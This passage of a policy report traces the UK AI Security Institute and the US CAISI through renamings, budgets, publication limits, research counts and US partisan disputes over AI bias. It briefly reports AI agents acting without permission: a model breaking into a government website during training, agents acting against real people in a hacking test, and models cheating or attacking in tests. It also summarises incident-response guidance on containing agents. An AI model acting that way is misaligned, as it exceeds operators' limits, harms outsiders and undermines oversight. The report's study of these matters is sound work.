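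A reasonable security argument still supports the measure. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a slanted answer may reflect a government's demands and not just an accident of the training data. If many Americans used such a model to learn about Taiwan or Hong Kong, a foreign government could influence what they believe. But the centre measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The British persuasion experiments, which asked participants for their opinions, are closer to a test of influence.

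The measure also covers only one government's narratives, so a model could repeat Russian propaganda or false claims by an American politician and still score well. A neutral study of political accuracy would have included both and raised the questions about bias that the administration wanted NIST to approach differently.

The centre has not included the measure in every later report. Its July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 covers general capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but not state narratives.

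### A director removed and an announcement deleted

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. Neither account mentions a disagreement about which risks the centre should study.

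His successor was Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May the centre announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. Developers often supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what it can do. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

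Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government's website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished a new executive order on testing (available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

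Trump signed that order on 2 June. In it, he asked companies to submit advanced models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Some officials thought he had told a new group to do what the centre was already doing. Days later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into practice. The Hindustan Times article's sources for this said some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross to gain more say over testing.

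OpenAI sided with the centre and called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. A company might prefer familiar technical staff to security officials who could delay its products. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow companies down.

The centre also had little influence on the administration's biggest AI decisions that summer. In June the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and restored it nearly three weeks later. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models just before Anthropic took it offline, and that officials briefed Fall on the model's capabilities, but that the results had little effect on the decision. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's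 AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned that month without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

### What the centre still published

The publication ban either ended quickly or did not cover everything. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about a month after the order. The centre found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. It then gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. If the safeguard reacts mainly to stated malice, it offers little protection against criminals who hide their purpose.

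Two weeks later the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested the model with the UK institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

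These reports complicate the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST also lists guidance from October and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It lists no reports on American models, though the centre clearly has results on them, since it used them for comparison in the assessments above.

This gap began before the 2026 ban. The last full reports on American models that NIST lists appear to be the joint tests with the UK institute from late 2024. Under its second name, the centre published assessments of one Chinese model after another and kept most of its 40 or more evaluations private. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how to get dangerous help from an unreleased model could itself be dangerous. But the published work details the weaknesses of Chinese models and includes American ones mostly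 as a baseline.

### A third name and the same duties

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that he thought the old term no longer adequately described the technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is better than people at every intellectual task. The centre's new name is misleading because most of its work concerns models that already exist.

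NIST's page for the renamed centre repeats Lutnick's six duties almost word for word. The only differences are that the duties now have "SI" in place of "AI" and no longer mention NIST's Information Technology Laboratory by name.

The consortium changed its name twice in 2026. NIST first removed "safety" and called it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One task group works on bias and the limitations of generative tools, so a subject that NIST had cut back in its March 2025 instructions returned about a year later. "Bias" here might mean discrimination, ideological bias or both. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so the task group's existence is weak evidence of much work on bias.

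By October the consortium was called the NIST SI Consortium and had a Task Group 8, on monitoring and containing AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of this group commented on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the centre's most important publication under its third name. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA).

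The guidance is about loss of control, which none of the six duties mentions. Its central term is "SI control incident", which means an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker tricks the agent, the agencies don't count the result as a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government website during training would probably qualify. So would an agent that made payments or moved physical machinery without permission, even if it never hacked anything.

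In the ten voluntary practices, the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. Developers should give each agent as little access as possible, monitor it for unexpected activity and be able to shut it down quickly. After an incident, they should check that containment works before restarting the agent, then notify the government and share information publicly.

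As in Britain, officials focused on security still worked on accidents without a human attacker. The American guidance came after a summer of real incidents that had brought loss of control much closer to being a "demonstrable" risk. It treats loss of control largely as an extension of cybersecurity. That approach suits agents that break out of computer systems better than it suits slower ways of losing control, such as relying on AI for decisions that people no longer understand.

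### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to put three of the centre's senior officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring its leaders closer to the administration's decisions on AI. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre remains part of NIST.

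Supporters of the move argue that it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps increase its funding of $10 million a year. Events in June partly support this argument. The White House was already making the main decisions about advanced models, and the centre's evaluations seemed to have little effect on them. Its findings might have more influence if its leaders worked directly with the people making those decisions.

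Critics fear that political appointees could change or bury findings inconvenient for the administration or the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs. No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has altered a test result. The evidence of withholding results is much stronger, because Cairncross, one of the two new supervisors, was among the officials who ordered the centre to stop publishing.

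His office has been secretive about the testing framework too. The White House reportedly completed it by its summer deadline but did not say publicly what was in it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

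The move could therefore make the centre more useful to the president but less useful to everyone else. That loss would matter because companies also choose their own outside evaluators and can limit their access. If a public body published its findings on American models, people could use them to check the companies' claims.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, raised a broader objection. He told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The US institute had never done much research on those risks, so the new reporting line takes little away from its work. But a future programme on them is now less likely, because one of the institute's supervisors is responsible for cybersecurity.

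No further change at the centre seems to have become public in the rest of November. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders' plans to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties with industry. Members of Congress had asked in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas for an answer.

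## Did staff, money and research move, or only the names?

Security risks take up about the same share of the UK institute's published work as they did before ministers renamed it in February 2025, while the share on loss of control has grown sharply. The institute still publishes a little on societal harms. It has far more money and staff than the US centre, but the public figures don't show how either body divides its resources between kinds of risk.

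### Budgets and staff

The official record of the UK institute's budget starts just after its name changed. The *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gives the institute a research budget of £69 million for the year from April 2025, up from an initial £66 million. DSIT recorded no spending for the year before, on the grounds that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". The institute had existed since November 2023, so DSIT probably meant that the institute first got its own line in the research budget in 2025-26. These accounts therefore can't show whether the institute's funding rose or fell when its name changed.

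In its next annual report, DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, which is 13% less than in 2025–26 before adjusting for inflation. The plan may change, because the government broke up DSIT the same month. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum, because he expected the reorganisation to take 12 months.

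The institute's technical team grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its blog, to over 100 technical staff by the 2026 annual report. The New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

The newspaper also reported that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 people earned that maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a fifth of the 2025–26 budget. So even a full list of who works on which risk would not show how most of the money is spent.

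Figures for the US centre come mainly from the press, and two comparisons with the UK institute seem to disagree. In the summer of 2026, Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding. In November, the Associated Press put the UK institute's budget at about eight times the centre's.

The Associated Press and Transformer give different budgets for the centre mainly because only Transformer included a loan. The Associated Press counted the centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years, and so reached $15 million for 2026.

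Neither outlet gives the British figure it used, but converting pounds to dollars suggests what it was. At The New York Times' exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the centre's $15 million. The planned average of £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million.

| Year | UK budget | UK staff | US budget | US staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate budget line | More than 30 researchers in May | – | – |
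| 2025 | £69 million | – | – | – |
| 2026 | About £60 million (four-year average) | Over 100 technical staff | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About 30 or fewer (estimate) |

A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure. British budget years start in April. The estimate of American staff comes from Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times as many people.

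The American figures can't show whether the centre grew or shrank when "safety" was removed from its name in June 2025, but there is some evidence that its work continued. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety a year after the renaming. The Associated Press later reported that staff had left but didn't say how many.

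Congress may give the centre more money. Transformer described a bill that would raise its funding to $20 million and a larger draft bill that would authorise $100 million. Even $100 million would only slightly exceed the British institute's budget for 2025–26.

### Sorting the UK institute's posts

DSIT's *Performance report* says the institute's new name reflected its focus on protecting against AI risks to national security. The institute's blog is the best public evidence of whether its research moved in that direction. It lists 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 from before 14 February 2025 and 72 from after. The list omits at least one post, in which AISI announced a grant programme in July 2025.

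The counts below follow these rules:

- Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and summary, whichever team wrote it.
- Posts about hacking, weapons, crime and safeguards against misuse count as security risks.
- Posts about models that act against their operators' wishes, and about how to oversee such models, count as loss of control.
- Posts about how people use AI and how it affects them count as societal harms.
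- Tools and techniques that suit any kind of test count as methods, as do two posts on the general progress of AI.
- Partnerships, grants, events, plans and reviews of the institute's work as a whole don't count towards the percentages.

| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | 1 (7%) | 7 (12%) |
| Security risks | 5 (33%) | 20 (34%) |
| Loss of control | 1 (7%) | 17 (29%) |
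| Methods | 8 (53%) | 15 (25%) |
| Total sorted | 15 | 59 |
| Left out | 10 | 13 |

The share of posts on security hardly changed. If posts on methods are also excluded, it fell from 5 of 7 to 20 of 44. The number of security posts rose because the institute now publishes more, but there is no sign that they displaced other subjects.

The largest change is in loss of control. This change began before the summer of 2026, when AI agents caused several serious incidents. Seven of the 17 posts came out in 2025, starting within two months of the renaming. The institute would probably have done more of this work under its old name too, because it was hiring quickly and models were getting better at acting on their own.

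The result for societal harms is much weaker evidence. There was only one such post before the renaming, a survey on whether AI should behave like a person, so one more would have doubled the total. Two of the seven later posts measure how people use AI agents and how much AI helps them at work, which are societal subjects but not really harms. The latest of the seven came out on 8 June 2026, and none of the 18 posts after it is mainly about society. That may not mean much, since there was also a gap of about five months after the renaming.

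#### Two hard cases

One post describes how to measure how much AI models help with fraud and cybercrime. This report counts it as a security risk because fraud is a serious crime, but AISI labels it "Societal Resilience". Two other posts, one on future crimes and one on child sexual abuse material, are hard to classify for the same reason. Counting all three as societal harms would give ten posts on society and 17 on security, so about a seventh of the posts counted as security depend on how one classifies crime.

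The other case is a 2026 incident report about AI agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test of hacking skills. Although the test was about security, the report counts as loss of control because it is about agents exceeding their instructions. Three more posts describe models that cheated or launched unauthorised attacks during hacking tests or simulations. Moving all four to security would leave 13 posts on loss of control, still far more than the one before the renaming.

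Societal harms make up a larger share of the institute's research agenda than of its posts. Two of the agenda's six risk areas, Human Influence and Societal Resilience, are mainly societal, compared with seven of the 44 later posts on particular risks. The agenda doesn't give the size of each team, so these two areas may not account for a third of the work.

### Grants before and after

The change is clearer in the institute's grants to outside researchers. Its first programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 and aimed to make society more resilient to AI risks. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 winners from over 300 applications. Each could receive up to £200,000, so together they could receive at most £4 million.

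Most of these projects study AI in ordinary use, for example in hospitals, courts and workplaces. Two concern privacy, which is not named in any of the institute's six risk areas. The institute had invited applications on social bias, but no project has bias or discrimination in its title. Projects on courts or public services could still examine bias.

The institute made the final selection itself and announced the winners in April 2025, seven weeks after ministers told it not to focus on bias. That instruction may have influenced the choice, but the list of winners doesn't show whether it did.

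The next programme, the Challenge Fund, opened less than three weeks after the renaming. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a total of £5 million and a focus on areas critical to national security, such as misuse. Like the old programme, the fund would also support research on AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy, according to AISI's *Grants* page, and the maximum grant was again £200,000.

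The largest programme, the Alignment Project, is about alignment, and so about preventing loss of control. The institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million. The round's total is nearly seven times the maximum that the systemic grants could have paid out.

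But much of the money may have come from the project's other backers, which include the Canadian and Australian institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. The £27 million therefore partly reflects what these organisations wanted to fund. AI companies have an interest in alignment research because it could make their products more reliable, and they have less reason to pay for studies of how AI affects workers or courts. The institute also said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so this unusually large round may exaggerate the long-term change.

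### What the figures miss

Counting posts gives a major study the same weight as a short note about software. The persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 participants count as one post, and so does a new tool for reading test transcripts. The percentages also exclude a November 2025 post about ten papers that the AI Security Institute was presenting at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

Secrecy distorts the count more. After the renaming, the blog had no post mainly about biology or chemistry until 26 October 2026, when two appeared on the same day. The institute may still have worked on biological weapons during those 20 months. The AI Security Institute lists dual-use science among its priorities but deliberately leaves the details out of its research agenda, and The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The true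 share of security work is therefore probably higher than a third, and it could have risen since 2025 without the blog showing it.

Advice to ministers and developers is also mostly unpublished, though some appears in the documents that companies release with new models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This suggests that the British work had more effect on those models, but the companies decide which findings to mention. The centre's own publications can't supply the missing information, because the White House restricted them in 2026.

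The count of posts is least useful for work that never began. No post from either period is mainly about bias, so the ministers' decision to exclude it does not change the totals. The institute described its early bias experiments in a general post about its approach to evaluations.

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute said that its tests covered "impacts on society" as well as hacking, weapons and autonomy. But since the renaming, its posts on particular models have been about hacking or misbehaviour. DSIT says the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026, so a repeat of the career-advice experiment could have covered many of them.

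## How did AI bias and content moderation become partisan issues in the United States?

As late as 2020, both parties in Congress supported research on AI bias. Over the next five years, many Republicans came to see it as part of a Democratic effort to control what people could say online. This is an example of partisan coding, in which people come to associate a subject with one political party.

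NIST published a study of face recognition software in December 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people more often when those people were Asian or African American than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. A year later, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary risk framework for AI and listed fairness and bias among the subjects it should cover.

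That instruction was part of a large defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, including that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms take down. Congress overrode the veto. Content moderation was therefore a partisan issue before AI bias became one.

### The dispute over social media

In 2020, social media companies began applying their rules on false or misleading posts to claims about COVID-19, and they applied similar rules to posts about that year's election. Federal officials regularly talked to the companies about both subjects, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). White House officials urged platforms to do more about vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent them examples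 of misleading posts. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, talked to them about election misinformation.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had pressured social media companies to censor lawful speech. The First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies, so the plaintiffs had to show that officials were responsible for the companies' decisions. A district court and an appeals court agreed that they were. The appeals court held that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the companies, which made their moderation decisions acts of the government.

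The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three on 26 June 2024, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Because they wanted to prevent future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that an official's actions would soon lead a platform to restrict one of them. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

The timing weakened the plaintiffs' case. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. The majority found that officials had played a part in at least some moderation decisions, but that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement.

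The majority neither cleared the officials nor found them at fault, but people on both sides read more into the ruling than that. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*, whose headline called the ruling a blow against conspiracy theories. Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024) still wrote of "coordinated censorship" in *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court*. The three dissenting justices also thought the officials' conduct was unconstitutional.

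When Trump returned to office, the plaintiffs in *Missouri v. Biden* had allies running the government they were suing. His administration settled the case in March 2026. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the agreement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content.

The agreement is narrow. According to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*, it lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials. Agencies may still contact platforms if they don't coerce them. The government did not admit wrongdoing, although *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Sen. Eric Schmitt's office, claimed that the settlement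 "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. Schmitt had brought the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general. Because the two sides already agreed, the settlement is weak evidence of what Biden's officials did.

### From social media to AI

In February 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee extended the argument to AI in a staff report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities. NSF had paid for AI tools that could help platforms and others identify misinformation, and the Republicans described these as tools for mass censorship.

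Later that month, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Its pictures of German soldiers from 1943 included Black and Asian people, and some of its American Founding Fathers weren't white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

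Google was trying to correct stereotyping, a real fault that the UK institute had also found in its tests of image generators. But the correction made Google's pictures less accurate, and anyone could see this without reading a technical paper. The episode gave conservatives their clearest example of work on bias causing an AI system to misrepresent the facts.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, suspected that the government was involved, although this was not part of Google's own explanation. On 2 March he wrote to a lawyer for Alphabet, Google's parent company, asking for documents on whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech in AI. NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024) reported that he also wanted to interview Gemini's senior director of product and the director of Google's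 responsible innovation team.

In March 2025, Jordan sent similar requests to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes them as letters, while Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls them subpoenas. According to Engadget, he wanted five years of their communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Researchers routinely use both terms for unequal treatment of people by race or sex, and Jordan was looking for evidence of censorship in discussions of that problem.

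A year later, the House Judiciary Committee was pursuing European regulators. *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with the European Commission and EU governments. The companies had by then handed over thousands of documents and communications with the Commission. Those documents may reveal a lot about European pressure, but they provide little evidence about whether Biden's officials censored AI.

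### Ted Cruz and the science agencies

Early criticism of the US institute was bipartisan and mostly about the quality of its science. Soon after the institute was created, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House science committee wrote to NIST to ask how it would award research money. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they warned that AI safety research suffered from self-referential findings, a lack of rigorous critique and disagreement about its scope.

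Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the criticism more ideological. He was the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. In July 2024 he sent the department a letter asking who was doing its AI work and who paid them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). One federal scheme lets outside organisations place their employees in government and pay their salaries. Cruz worried that donors and large AI companies were using it to shape policy in their own interests.

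Cruz was suspicious of both researchers on discrimination and researchers on catastrophic AI risk, and treated both as part of Biden's AI programme, although the two groups often compete for attention and disagree about priorities. He objected to AI staff whose salaries came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risks. He named Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, as an official with close ties to a leading AI company. He also called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" used to justify "policing and potential censorship of AI algorithms".

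Later in 2024, Cruz made a broader claim in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*, saying that more than a quarter of NSF spending was going to "left-wing ideological crusades". That figure depends on what counts as ideological, and his staff relied heavily on keyword searches to find the grants. A search for words about race or sex can find political advocacy, but also a study of whether a medical device works equally well for everyone.

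Cruz also blocked a 2024 bill that would have given the US institute a permanent basis in law, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Todd Young, a Republican who had sponsored the bill, was willing to rename the institute to win support. When the second Trump administration considered cuts at NIST, Young and fellow Republican senators Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran defended the agency. At least some Republicans therefore saw the name as a political problem they could fix without ending the work.

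Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had received federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* also mentions the group's comments to NIST on labelling synthetic content and its support for state laws on AI discrimination. Cruz described the group's federal work as pushing an "AI 'safety' agenda", so by then he was using "safety" to refer to societal harms too.

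He was still concerned about political bias. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Part II of Shut Your App* page lists a letter in which he complained about left-wing bias on Wikipedia and its effect on AI systems. Democrats had come to use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of groups, while Republicans used it to mean political slant.

### What changed in government in 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order titled "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship." He accused Biden's administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship. The order barred federal employees from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech and required the attorney general to investigate what agencies had done over the previous four years. The 2026 settlement in the Missouri case made part of that policy enforceable in court.

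The administration soon cut the work. In February, CISA put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave, and the Justice Department closed an FBI task force on foreign influence. In April, NSF began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity. Some researchers recovered their money through the courts, and in June a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. CISA continued its security work, and in 2026 it wrote guidance on AI incidents with the US centre.

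Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view of AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as Black. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

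Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had probably started planning the change before Vance spoke, so the timing is weak evidence that the speech caused it. In March, NIST asked research partners to reduce "ideological bias", and in June, Howard Lutnick complained about censorship.

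#### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, an obvious reference to Gemini. The order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model should give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty.
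- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The White House budget office issued guidance that December requiring agencies to put the principles into their contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. At a minimum, agencies had to get basic documents from vendors about how the model works and how people should use it, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that needed more detail could ask vendors about the instructions built into a model and how they tested it for bias.

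The order is therefore itself a demand about bias, and applying it requires the same kind of political judgement as studying discrimination or counting party narratives in DeepSeek's answers, as the US centre did.

The administration can reasonably reply that a government may choose what it buys, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. But developers often sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract may reach other customers too.

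#### The unfinished risk framework

On the same day, Trump told NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. More than a year later, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) was still the current version, and the agency described its replacement as "in progress".

NIST has completed other work under the plan. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse and malfunction. Revising a framework that many organisations already use is harder than reporting on a workshop, so the delay doesn't prove that NIST is reluctant to make the changes.

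The revision may also change less than its critics fear. The instruction clearly applies to a passage in which NIST advises organisations to consider diversity when choosing who manages AI risks. But the instruction doesn't mention harmful bias, so NIST could follow it fully and still treat managing such bias as part of trustworthy AI.

### Did the work steer speech or measure unfairness?

Conservatives argue that officials can influence speech without banning anything. A company may give in to a polite request from an agency that could investigate it or write new rules for its industry. Cruz held hearings on this kind of informal pressure, known as jawboning.

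AI could make such pressure more effective and harder to notice. People can often tell when a platform deletes a post, but chatbot users rarely know why they got a particular answer. Even voluntary guidance from NIST could matter if buyers and courts come to expect companies to follow it. On this view, research on "harmful" bias gives officials a scientific reason to favour some opinions over others.

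Defenders of the research reply that most of it measures how AI systems treat people. Neither NIST's face recognition tests nor the British career-advice experiment examined anyone's opinions. A false face match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Developers can still decide for themselves how to respond to such results.

The conservative objection is strongest when officials ask companies to remove particular lawful posts. It has some merit when applied to public funding for tools that find misinformation, because a platform or an official could use them to suppress accurate but unpopular claims. It is weakest when applied to measuring unequal treatment, particularly in systems that match faces or rank job applicants.

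Chatbots are a harder case because they produce speech. A developer who corrects unequal advice has to change what the model writes, and a careless correction can make the system less truthful, as happened with Gemini. That risk is a good reason to test corrections as well as the original fault. Developers still need to measure the fault, because otherwise they can't tell whether a correction worked.

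### Do voters divide in the same way?

Polls suggest that voters are less divided over AI bias than politicians are. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 registered voters on a proposed test for AI programs that make important decisions about people. The test would check whether a program might break regulations, make biased decisions or have security weaknesses. In the survey, 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported the test.

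The best comparison on security comes from a poll of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in April and May 2025. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose to keep the rules.

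The gap between the parties was 12 points in the Maryland poll and nine in Gallup's. The three-point difference is too small to show that bias divides voters more than security does, especially as the polls used different questions in different years. The Maryland question also combined bias with security weaknesses, so some people may have supported the test only for its security benefits. A question about bias alone, or one that mentioned race, might have produced a larger gap.

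Voters also partly agree about political slant. In a 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers that 24 language models gave to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most models leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. The study measured perceptions, which depend on people's own views as well as on the models.

All three surveys came before the "woke AI" order and the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Republican politicians have continued to support public testing for security. Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the US centre publish its evaluations again, arguing that this would help maintain America's competitive edge in AI (Sen. Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

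## Does a national-security framing protect work on catastrophic risk?

By 2025, many Republicans distrusted research on AI bias and misinformation but still supported testing AI for hacking and weapons risks. An institute might therefore hope to escape cuts by describing its work as national security. The UK institute and the US centre both adopted security language that year, and both still exist. But the White House sidelined the US centre a year later, and the Trump administration also cut offices that had worked on security from the start.

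### Securitisation theory

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional attention or measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains how the process works.

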